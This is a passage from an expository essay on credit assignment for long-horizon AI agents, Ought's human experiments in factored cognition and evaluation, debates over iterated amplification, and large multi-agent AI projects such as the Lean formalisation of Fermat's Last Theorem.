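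A good critic can greatly reduce the number of runs a test needs. In the two-option example, every final result is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is about 0.5. If a critic's estimates soon after the decision had a standard deviation of 0.1, the same test would need about 390 runs per option instead of 9,800.

That saving depends on the critic ranking the two options correctly. Averaging over many runs removes random variation but not a consistent error. If the critic underrates the better option by more than two percentage points relative to the other, extra runs make the agent more confident in the wrong choice.

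Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested how well critics rank actions in two simulated environments for language-model agents, ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and WebShop (online shopping). They sampled several actions from the same point in a task, continued the task to the end several times after each one, and compared the critic's ranking with the results. The critic's accuracy fell as the distance to the end grew, and it approached chance for the most distant decisions. The critic could still predict rewards to some extent, so a critic can estimate roughly how a task is going without identifying which action would help.

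This is a serious weakness for slow work, where many of the most important decisions come early. The problem can arise with far fewer than 20,000 decisions, since ALFWorld tasks take only a few dozen steps.

### Moving the reward to an earlier step

Temporal-difference learning can take a long time to propagate a reward back through thousands of steps. RUDDER, a method that Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids this by redistributing the reward. A network trained on complete episodes learns to predict the final reward from the events so far. The method then replaces the original rewards with the changes in that prediction.

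Suppose an agent picks up a key at step 100 and uses it to open a treasure chest at step 10,000, for a reward of 1. The network learns that picking up the key raises the expected reward from 0.1 to 0.9. Step 100 therefore receives 0.8, and the other 0.2 is spread over the rest of the episode. The total is still 1, but the agent gets most of the credit 9,900 steps sooner.

Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, use a language model to divide a reward among the earlier events that help explain it. The model reads a record of the episode, picks out these events and gives each a weight. The reward is split in proportion to the weights, so with weights of 0.6 and 0.2, a reward of 10 becomes 7.5 for one event and 2.5 for the other. The process can continue backward to the causes of those events without changing the total reward.

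The new method was tested in Crafter, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials to make tools, with all rewards held back until the end. Ordinary training did little better than random play. In episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the new method earned about twice the reward of an earlier method that also used a language model. The language model already contains a good deal of information about cause and effect, so the agent has less to discover by trial and error.

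Redistributing reward does not give a long task the safety that a short episode is supposed to provide. An agent that cares only about the next step's reward will still work towards the treasure if that reward reflects progress towards it. What Carlsmith calls the incentivized episode still extends to the treasure as long as the predictor keeps learning from the agent's own results.

Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019, starts from the outcome and looks back. It compares the probability of an action given the outcome with its original probability:

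P(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s)

Suppose an agent chooses each of the two options in the earlier example half the time. Among its successful runs, 0.52/(0.50 + 0.52), or about 51%, used the better option, so the ratio is about 0.51/0.50, or 1.02. An action that makes no difference has a ratio of 1 and earns no special credit. But telling 51% from 50% by counting runs takes about as much data as before. The method saves data only if a model can estimate the ratio from what it has learned about similar situations.

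*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) makes that estimate with the language model being trained. The model calculates how likely its own action was, first from the information it had at the time and then with the final observation added. Actions that look more likely in hindsight receive more weight when the method compares attempts that passed through the same state. A small model trained this way succeeded on 96.35% of ALFWorld tasks, about 5.5 percentage points more than an earlier method that also compared attempts state by state. Chakrabarti and Indurthi caution that the weights measure relevance and do not show that an action caused the outcome.

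### Credit for each turn of a language-model agent

Much of the work on credit assignment in 2026 concerns language-model agents that act in turns, for example by searching the web, reading the results and searching again. In GRPO, a common training method, the agent attempts the same task several times. Every turn in an attempt gets the same credit, based on how that attempt's final result compares with the group's average.

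Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured the effects of this problem on ALFWorld. A small model trained with GRPO succeeded on 76.7% of tasks that needed at most four steps, but only 53.5% of those that needed more than seven. During training, 39–47% of attempts reached at least one intermediate goal before failing, yet received the same zero reward as attempts that achieved nothing. At the worst point, over 40% of the actions that recurred in identical situations got positive credit in some attempts and negative credit in others.

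They addressed this by rewarding milestones, such as picking up an object or heating it, and judging the actions that led to a milestone only against other attempts that reached it. A later failure then counts much less against good early actions. Success on the longer tasks rose to 92.9%. However, the method depends on milestones that can be checked immediately and reliably mark progress. ALFWorld reports when an object is hot, whereas a research team may not know for years whether an encouraging result was progress.

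Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, give credit to individual searches when the correct answer is already known. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model reads everything found so far, and the method calculates how probable that model finds the correct answer. Let d_k be the average negative log-probability of the answer after k calls, plus a small constant. It shrinks as the answer becomes easier to predict. The basic credit for the next call is

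log(d_k / d_{k+1})

A call that halves d earns a credit of log 2, or about 0.69, while a useless call earns 0 and a misleading one earns a negative credit. Over T calls, these credits add up to log(d_0/d_T), so the agent can't raise the total with pointless searches. The full method also spreads credit over neighbouring turns and combines it with the final result.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions, this training raised one model's score from 7.2 to 35.6 and a larger model's from 8.4 to 42.6. Both comparisons are with the same model before training, so they don't show how much of the gain came from turn-level credit. The method also needs the correct answer in advance, which isn't available when someone proposes a new drug or company.

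To deal with unreliable critics, Liu and colleagues had the critic also predict whether the task would eventually succeed. Changes in that prediction provide extra credit, which training weights less when the predictions have been poor. Their method averaged 49.12 on AppWorld, where agents carry out requests using simulated apps, compared with 26.68 for ordinary training with a critic. Another recent method scored slightly higher, at 50.39.

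The final result is still useful when each step gets its own credit. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares whole-episode and step-level credit on ALFWorld. A small model succeeded on 85.94% of tasks with whole-episode credit alone, 84.60% with step-level credit alone, and 96.88% with a mixture of the two adjusted for each decision.

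### How much information a long episode yields

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that long episodes teach a model very little for the computation they use. A success-or-failure result provides at most one bit of information, and a full bit only when the two outcomes are equally likely. If the model writes 10,000 tokens before it gets the result, it learns at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. With a million tokens, the limit is a millionth of a bit.

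By contrast, a model learning to predict the next token of existing text gets new information from every token, which Ord estimates at about 3 bits per token for most of training. On the longest tasks, reinforcement learning therefore provides roughly a millionth as much information as next-token prediction for the same computation.

A result provides even less information about any single decision. In the example with success rates of 50% and 52%, one result contains almost one bit of information, but only about 0.0003 bits concern which option is better. The rest reflects everything else that affected the run.

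Ord himself raises several objections to the argument. These figures are upper limits, and a model may not absorb all the information either kind of training offers. Scores for partial success can provide more than one bit. Knowing whether a task succeeded may also be far more useful than knowing the exact wording of an obscure online comment. By the time Ord wrote, reinforcement learning had clearly produced large gains in mathematics and programming. Ord guesses that the low yield limits how broadly a model improves more than how good it becomes at the tasks it trains on.

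The turn-level methods give a partial answer because they get many signals from one episode, but they need a source for the added information. Wang and colleagues get it from milestones that the environment reveals, and Tao and colleagues get it from the known answer.

In a companion essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from using 100 times more computation when running a model. The research group Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. Cheaper computation makes low-yield training more affordable, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a result that takes five years.

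### Steps and years

OpenAI Five's simulated matches involved many decisions but very little waiting. They ran at about half normal speed, because this let the computers run slightly more than twice as many matches at once. The 45,000 years of experience came from tens of thousands of processors working in parallel.

The system also sent data for training after every 34 seconds of game time, which took about a minute to run, rather than waiting for matches to finish. By early April 2019 the main run had gone through about 220,000 versions of the policy, and each could build on what the earlier ones had learned.

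Suppose a funder has ten years, unlimited money and a choice between two ways of running five-year research programmes. The funder starts 19,600 programmes at once, half of each kind. If the gap between the two is two percentage points, the results in year five probably show which is better. The funder uses those results to design a second set of programmes, whose results arrive in year ten.

If results take five years to arrive, ten years allow two learning cycles. Starting a million programmes at once would make each lesson more precise or answer more questions in the same cycle, but it would not add a third cycle. Starting a new set every year would bring in results every year from year five onwards, but programmes designed in response to the first results still could not produce their own results before year ten.

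Late results can also be harder to use. When Berner and colleagues deliberately delayed the training data by about eight versions of the policy, or only a few minutes, learning slowed considerably. Earlier in the project, the data had sometimes been several hours old, and updates based on it were often useless or harmful. The data came from a policy that training had already replaced. Some algorithms tolerate old data better, but a team that gets its results after five years may also find that its methods, staff and field have changed.

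A critic could shorten the wait by predicting the five-year result from the first year's progress, but without past records it would have nothing to learn from until year five. BoMAI's log of resolved events has the same limitation. RUDDER and hindsight credit assignment also need completed episodes. Corcoll and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes in real-world systems arrive slowly and that people can't replay events freely as they can in a fast simulator.

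These methods therefore handle a delay of many steps much better than a delay of years. They can find the one useful decision among thousands once they have enough results, which can come from old records. Without such records, a team that can't wait has to judge the work early or find parts it can check sooner.

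## Experiments in which people solve problems in small pieces

Hard tasks would suit short episodes if someone could split them into short, self-contained pieces. Each worker would need only enough time for one piece, and an overseer could reward the piece as soon as the worker finished it. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that many workers can solve hard thinking tasks together even if each sees only one small, self-contained piece. Ought (2018), a nonprofit research organisation, set out to explore this hypothesis and ran several experiments with human participants over the next two years.

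In factored cognition, the pieces have to be more isolated than in ordinary teamwork. A worker who solves part of a physics problem shouldn't need to know what the problem is, or even that it concerns physics, whereas engineers who design an electric car's battery know they are helping to build a car.

### Iterated amplification

Much of the interest in the hypothesis comes from iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for building a capable AI out of short stretches of human-like work. It starts with a model that imitates a person working for a short time, such as ten minutes or a day. Developers can collect thousands of examples of ten minutes' work, but very few of ten years' work. Training then repeats a cycle:

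1. A person H receives a hard question, splits it into subquestions, gives these to copies of the current model A_n, and combines the answers. This step is amplification.
2. A new model, A_{n+1}, learns to give the group's answer directly, without delegating anything. This step is distillation.
3. The new model takes the place of the old one, and the cycle starts again.

If every question leads to two subquestions, the first round imitates a group of 3 workers, the second a group of 7, and round n a group of 2^(n+1) − 1. After 100 rounds, the imagined group has more than 10^30 members. Nobody has to assemble it, because each round uses the current model only twice per question. But each round copies the previous model's mistakes and may add new ones.

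Supporters of the idea give the example of choosing where to buy a house. The buyer may have hundreds of cities to consider, each with dozens of neighborhoods, and dozens of things to check about each neighborhood. Copies of the buyer could divide this work so that none had to work for long. One could look into safety in a neighborhood and another into prices there. Others would combine those findings into a verdict on the neighborhood, and others would compare neighborhoods in pairs until one was left.

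Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, doubted that research would split so easily. He imagined workers who start out knowing only arithmetic and each have a single day, barely enough time to learn algebra. He didn't see how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that depends on calculus. No worker would have time to understand the method, so the understanding would have to exist in the messages passed between them, and no individual could tell whether the group was using it well. Christiano replied that they disagreed about how far thinking can be decomposed, and hoped to settle the disagreement by finding simple tasks to test.

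In all of Ought's experiments, someone could check the answer immediately. That made it easier to see whether splitting the work had succeeded, but it also means the experiments provide no direct evidence about tasks with delayed feedback.

### Ten minutes per programmer

Between September and November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran an experiment for Ought in which programmers worked in relay. They tried puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. A simple example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player saw only the puzzle and had ten minutes to leave notes and code in shared files. Then a new player, who had seen none of the earlier work, took over for ten minutes. This continued until someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm automatically. One of these players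 would have needed about 20 to 90 minutes to solve a puzzle alone.

The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 puzzles, worked for a total of 48 hours and solved four. Each puzzle got an average of 72 minutes, or about seven turns. A lone programmer might not have finished the harder ones in that time either, so the result is not a clear failure.

In the longest chain, 41 players spent nearly seven hours on a puzzle called Pandigital Step Numbers and made substantial progress. However, one line of their program recorded the first digit of a number incorrectly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. Goldhaber thought it had probably contributed to their failure. The program had become too large for anyone to understand and debug in ten minutes. On another puzzle, players reached an answer after 13 turns that was off by only 0.00000001. The website could reject a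 wrong answer instantly, but the players still had a credit assignment problem because they didn't know whose contribution to fix.

In one turn that a player later described as going well, the notes on a problem about prime numbers showed that the next step was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime. The player could do that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. In other turns, the player opened ten pages of notes with no obvious next step and spent the whole turn reading. Some players therefore used their turns to tidy the notes for whoever came next. Ought also found it helpful when players wrote tests for parts of the program and kept a list that separated tasks ready to start from tasks that still needed defining.

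These habits took practice, since a good relay player has to resist trying to solve as much as possible alone, and most of the volunteers played only a few times. Goldhaber concluded that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person on this kind of puzzle, but declined to say by how much. Most of the puzzles remained unsolved, so nobody knows how long the relay would have needed to finish them. Some volunteers couldn't have solved the puzzles alone, so splitting up the work may not explain every failure. Players might also have found better strategies with more experience.

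### Ninety seconds per question

A relay lets players divide the work however they like. In late 2018 Ought also tested a stricter arrangement in which the work forms a tree. Each participant sees one question and either answers it or writes subquestions, which go to people who see nothing else. Seven to ten people took part in each of seven one-hour sessions, working mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. In most sessions they had 90 seconds for each piece.

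A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, roughly twelve times as long. Sessions ended after an hour, so participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought was confident that participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more time and practice, and judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

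The rush was itself a problem, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write (to about 400 characters) rather than how long they could think. These limits are separate for an episodic agent, which may be able to read a great deal in a short episode.

Ought also introduced "oracles", people who knew the full background and answered any subquestion that was clearly easy to split further. This let the other participants spend their time on the branches where decomposition seemed most likely to fail.

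### From producing answers to judging them

In March 2019 Ought switched from asking people to produce answers in pieces to asking them to judge answers in pieces. A participant would, for example, decide which of two proposed answers was better instead of listing the nouns in a sentence. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives the reasons. If an expert or an AI can already produce good answers, there is little point in reproducing that ability with a tree of small tasks. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Finally, any interesting task needed an extremely large tree, and once oracles handled the easy branches, the experiments already looked a lot like evaluation.

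The last reason is that a method of evaluation can supply a reward for training, because it measures how bad an imperfect imitation of good work is. Examples of good work only show an AI what to imitate. Evaluation also connects decomposition more closely to MONA, whose overseer has to decide how good a proposed action is. If that decision can be split into manageable questions, a group of people could make it for a plan that none of them could assess alone.

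Ought's first version was a game in which a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, far less than the full review. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers. One was honest, and the other tried to make a wrong answer sound right, but their quotes from the review had to be accurate. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each question started a new game with a new judge, who had to decide which expert's reply to believe.

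These trees also grew too large. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months, and the game still had no result. Ought responded by having the two experts agree on one branch to explore and concede the rest. It also stopped waiting for good strategies to emerge from play, because participants tended to find tricks that worked only for music reviews. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably.

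### Film reviews, one step at a time

In the next experiment, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), William Saunders and colleagues at Ought replaced the game with arguments written in advance. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then built the best case for the claim, true or not, as a claim tree. At depth 1, the tree consisted of the claim and supporting quotations. At depth 2, subclaims supported the main claim, and quotations supported each subclaim. A second expert attacked the argument, but only by adding other quotations from the review.

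Each judge saw one step of the tree, without the review or the other steps. One judge might see the main claim with its subclaims and estimate how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Another might see a subclaim and its quotations. A claim passed only if the judges accepted every step.

At least four people judged each step. To combine their estimates, the researchers took a chosen percentile and compared it with a threshold. For example, if four judges give 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step fails at a threshold of 50%. A low percentile gives the most skeptical judges the most influence.

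The analysis covers 2,722 judgements of 49 claims, of which 24 were true and 25 false. People who saw a claim without an argument did no better than chance. For arguments of depth 2, the result depended heavily on the rule. In the table below, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that were accepted, and accuracy is the share of all 49 claims classified correctly. The counts in the last three rows follow from the published percentages.

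| Percentile | Threshold | Claims accepted | True claims among them | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 11 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The researchers chose the settings in the first row after seeing the data, looking for the rule that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. In effect, that rule rejected a claim if almost any judge of any step put its likelihood below about 23%. Rejecting all 49 claims without reading them would have given an accuracy of 0.51, so even the best row is a modest improvement. The high precision also depends on very few cases, since accepting two more false claims would have lowered it from 0.91 to 0.77.

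Depth 1 reached an accuracy of 0.65 with its own fitted settings. Ought acknowledged that the results don't show whether the extra layer of subclaims helped. The question matters for factored cognition, which relies on larger trees to handle harder questions.

Under the weakest-link rule, larger trees require more accurate judges. Suppose judges wrongly reject 10% of sound steps, and that these errors are independent. A true claim with four steps would pass about 66% of the time, but one with 40 steps would pass only 1.5% of the time. For the longer claim to pass about two-thirds of the time, the error rate would have to fall to 1% per step. It might fall somewhat if the steps in a larger tree were simpler, and combining more judges would remove some random mistakes. But the judges in this experiment disagreed widely about the same steps, even though the arguments were short.

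### The high-school activists

A false claim can survive even when every judge behaves sensibly. In one failure, an expert defended the false claim that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert quoted two passages from the review, one describing the activists as rich kids angry at their parents and the other calling them slumming brats. A judge who saw only these quotations could reasonably think the claim more likely true than false.

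The reviewer actually meant immature people in their twenties. Anyone who read the whole review would have seen this, because several remarks indicated their age, including one that showed a member of the group had graduated from college. But the second expert could reply only with quotations of up to about 200 characters, and no passage that short overturned the impression, because the evidence was spread through a review that might be 5,000 characters long. Ought describes the general pattern as a claim that looks more than 60% likely given the quotation, but less than 10% likely given the quotation and the full text.

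Judges also rejected some claims that the experts considered true, apparently because short quotations convey some kinds of evidence badly. In one review, a paragraph describing a film's scenes gave a favorable impression of the film, although no single sentence contained much information about the film's quality.

Ought proposed letting the second expert write an objection in plain words, such as "these people are adults", and support it with several quotations. That would probably have caught the problem with the activists. But it requires someone who has read the whole review and noticed the problem, whereas the hope behind factored cognition is that nobody needs to know everything about a very large task. A research programme or a business has far more scattered context than a film review.

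The study could also have made the method look better than it is, because the claims came from Ought's own staff, who knew the aim of the experiment and had instructions to choose claims that a depth-2 tree could support well. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) presented the results to AI safety researchers, and Wei Dai commented that they did not seem very conclusive. The announcement *Ought will host a factored cognition “Lab Meeting”* describes Ought's later work on decomposing the reasoning of language models.

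### Wentworth's critique

In a 2022 essay, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that ordinary working life had already shown that people are bad at splitting problems. He compared the tree in iterated amplification to an infinite bureaucracy. Most people in real bureaucracies are trying to help, he wrote, but the results are poor because coordination is hard and few people are good at it. He called the essay a rant and warned that it was more one-sided than his considered opinion.

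One of Wentworth's examples is a contract. A business owner knows what the contract has to achieve, and a lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects an owner who is also a legal expert to write a much better contract than the pair would, even though people have had centuries, and plenty of financial incentive, to find a way to help the pair do as well. A commenter who had worked on engineering teams said similarly that ten people can design a better device than one, but only because they constantly explain things to each other until their knowledge overlaps. For example, the best solution to a problem with a laser is sometimes to change the software, and a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would never find it.

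Another commenter objected that companies wouldn't keep hiring if dividing up work were useless. Wentworth agreed that a hundred people achieve more than one, since they can work a hundred times as many hours, and that production lines divide work very well. Factored cognition is the stronger claim that a group can succeed when no member does a large part of the thinking. For this to work as a general method, nearly every subproblem has to be divisible, and a single important one that isn't could ruin the result.

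Dai replied that the comparison with human institutions might not hold. Economists attribute much of the waste in organisations to people having different goals, he argued, but copies of one AI could all share the same goals. The copies could also spend almost unlimited effort on coordination. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups where about 20 people broadly shared a goal and still had coordination problems. He also worried that in a huge tree, the messages most likely to reach the top would be those that workers found compelling, whether or not they were true.

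Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, was more hopeful. A company has to teach its procedures to every employee, but if one model fills every role, its developers can work out an elaborate procedure once and use it everywhere. Shah thought the relay players might have done much better with a procedure agreed in advance. Before anyone played, he had guessed that on one hard puzzle, which he expected to take about five hours alone, a relay would be more than 50 times slower than one person working alone and would need some 1,500 players. A 45-minute puzzle seemed more feasible to him, perhaps because the fifth player would ignore the notes and solve it. Wentworth heard from a participant that something like this did happen.

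The two sides therefore agreed fairly closely about what the relay would show but disagreed about what it implied for AI. According to Wentworth, Christiano said in 2019 that he would return to more foundational research if the experiments failed, and by 2022 he had largely done so.

### Trees too large to test with people

Shah also argued that a hundred rounds of iterated amplification would approximate a group vastly larger than any human organisation, which might use methods that no small team could. Defenders of the proposal had already accepted that a small number of people, without extra tools, would probably not solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read. On this view, iterated amplification could work even if every affordable human trial failed.

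Trials with human workers can reach only a limited depth. The 195 assignments in the unfinished music-review game would fill a tree of two-way splits only seven or eight levels deep. A tree with 20 levels needs about a million workers. At ten minutes each, that is 175,000 hours, or nearly 90 years of full-time work for one person. Distillation would avoid most of this work, but language models in 2018 and 2019 were too weak to replace the workers.

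Wentworth found the argument unconvincing because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He pointed out that one could defend almost any idea by saying that everything might change at an enormous scale. The human trials show that the overhead is large in small trees, but they don't settle what happens in large ones. Supporters still need evidence that the overhead stops growing in large trees, or that something else makes up for it.

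A larger tree also can't supply information that nobody has yet. A million copies of the house buyer could check every neighborhood this week, but none could report how each one will have changed in ten years. When a commenter asked Wentworth whether the tree would do better if its workers could run experiments to answer many of their subquestions, he said this would make him a lot more optimistic. But as with the five-year research programmes, extra workers can't shorten a series of experiments in which each depends on the results of the last.

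## AI systems that complete very large tasks in small pieces

Language models can now replace the human workers who limited the size of Ought's trees. Developers have used them on tasks with a million steps or tens of thousands of pieces.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing without a mistake is pⁿ. A worker who gets 99.9% of steps right has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing 10,000. To have a 90% chance of finishing a million steps, the worker can make only about one error per ten million steps.

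Splitting a task doesn't change this arithmetic by itself, but it helps if workers make fewer mistakes on small pieces or if someone can catch a mistake before it spreads. An early experiment by the research group EleutherAI had only the first of these benefits. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had to evaluate nested expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. On the simplest ones, it was right 66% of the time when it worked outwards from the innermost bracket and 15% when it answered directly. With three levels of nesting, the figures fell to 17% and 2%. One wrong step was enough to spoil the answer because nothing corrected it.

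Worked steps did not help GPT-3 on multiple-choice word problems, where it also had to work out which calculations to do. It scored about 22%, compared with 20% for guessing.

### A million moves without a mistake

Voting can provide the missing error correction. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models working alone could solve the puzzle with five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) but failed with more.

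Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a separate agent:

1. The agent reads the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It replies with the next move and the resulting position.
2. The system discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format.
3. It asks for more replies until one answer leads every other by k votes.
4. The winning position goes to the next agent.

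If each reply is right with probability p, and the wrong replies all agree with one another (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power 1,048,575 gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle.

| Replies that are right | Lead of 2 votes | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 | Lead of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 35% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
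| 99% | Almost 0 | 34% | 98.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 97.6% |

A small increase in the lead therefore makes up for a much less reliable model. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long takes slightly more than ten times as much computation.

This works well only if the pieces are small. If each agent had to make 1,000 moves at 99% reliability per move, only about one attempt in 23,000 would be fully correct. By the paper's formula, the million-step task would then cost more than 10,000 times as much as with one move per agent.

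The researchers used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering, and accepted a move once it led by three votes. The model had the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models they compared, saving thousands of dollars. Each move needed at least three replies, so the run took over three million, and it solved the puzzle without an error.

Voting fails if copies of a model tend to make the same mistake. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding suspicious replies greatly reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

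The experiment also depended on knowing the decomposition in advance. Meyerson and colleagues had defined a step as one move and gave every agent a strategy that solves the puzzle in its instructions. They distinguish execution, which they tested, from insight, which means finding the strategy. They also had agents propose and vote on ways to split a problem, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether some important problems have no usable decomposition, or none that anyone could find at a reasonable cost.

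For slow work, voting has the same weakness as a biased critic. If most copies of a model overrate a business plan, requiring a larger vote lead only makes the system more likely to choose it.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 29,511 pieces

In mathematics, proof-checking software provides a stronger check than voting. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's AI model Claude rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the proof-checking language Lean. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had expected this job, known as formalisation, to take years, but the agents finished it in 11 days.

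The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University research group, describes as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Each piece of work is a "card" that contains one statement and, once an agent has proved it, the proof. A proof needs only the statements of earlier results, so agents can work on many cards at once. Every agent can see in the tree which statements remain open.

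People set the goal and occasionally the priorities, but according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the final theorem. The agents chose the small pieces by writing the intermediate statements, while the large pieces came from a published, simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof. With that guide, about 97% of the theorems the agents proved on the platform ended up in the final proof.

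Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but an agent can still waste hours trying to prove a false statement. Other agents therefore usually reviewed each statement before an agent tried to prove it. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing that a certain case held. Another agent computed that case and found a counterexample before any agent had tried to prove the lemma.

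Prove2Me checks each proof only against the statements it relies on, so the team also had to check that the pieces fitted together. They recompiled all 29,511 cards, built them as one project and ran two independent checking programs, which accepted the proof.

Working in isolation caused problems that none of these checks measured. In an assessment written after the run, Claude found that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files were word-for-word repeats of another. One basic lemma appeared in over 300 files. A later update to Lean and its main library changed 26% of the proof files, and most of those needed individual repair. The proof is correct, but it will be hard to read, extend or maintain.

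By November the job took 30 hours with a newer model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof using general tools and a shared database.

### A published plan with a mistake in it

People did more of the planning when Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups. Cureton and colleagues show the initial blueprint the company gave its agents, which had 108 milestones drawn from 139 papers and books. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) that these milestones came to about 380 smaller tasks.

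A blueprint based on published work can inherit that work's mistakes. Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record and many trivial errors. The most serious departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to Huxiu, a claim in a 1986 proof was false, so the agents could not follow the planned route. The repair required a new theorem, which came out of work with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon and built on a theory Solomon published in 1976.

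The plan therefore had to change during the work, as it would in most research. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so the 24-day project exposed a mistake that had been in print for 40 years.

### Ten thousand agents on an open problem

OpenAI's agents had no finished proof to follow when they started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for about 90 years. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit, even if the motion starts smoothly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff and agents shared the work.

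On 1 September, staff gave groups of agents several famous open problems, along with some easier related ones. Different groups received different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.

After about 50 hours of work, nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the prize problems, so they moved agents to it from the others and gave them the Euler result. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the other groups. Eighty-eight hours after the first agents had started, a group of about 10,000 agents found a proof that the flow can break down. Another model then took 17 hours to formalise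 the proof in Lean.

Agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, or about 270 for each member of the final group. They wrote about 130 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the Fermat project used in August. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, an OpenAI researcher put the computing cost at several million dollars.

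This is weak evidence for factored cognition, because staff divided the agents mainly by version and approach, and agents in the same group could share ideas freely. The groups were more like the engineering teams in the debate over Wentworth's essay, whose members keep explaining things to each other.

| Project | Agents | Who chose the pieces | Check on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi | One for each of 1,048,575 moves | The researchers | Votes on every move |
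| Fermat's Last Theorem | Dozens, for 11 days | The agents, following a published proof | Other agents reviewed statements, and Lean checked proofs |
| Finite simple groups | Dozens, for 24 days | Axiom's staff made the first plan from published work | Lean checked every step |
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 in the successful group, over 88 hours | Staff chose the versions and moved agents between problems | Lean checked the finished proof |

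### Notes for the next agent

Agents on long projects need written notes because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Without good records, an agent may forget an earlier decision, drift from its goal or declare a half-finished job done. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe how the software around a model can get it through a long task by summarising or discarding earlier work, though this risks losing something important. They find that this software often limits the length of the tasks an agent can finish more than the model does.

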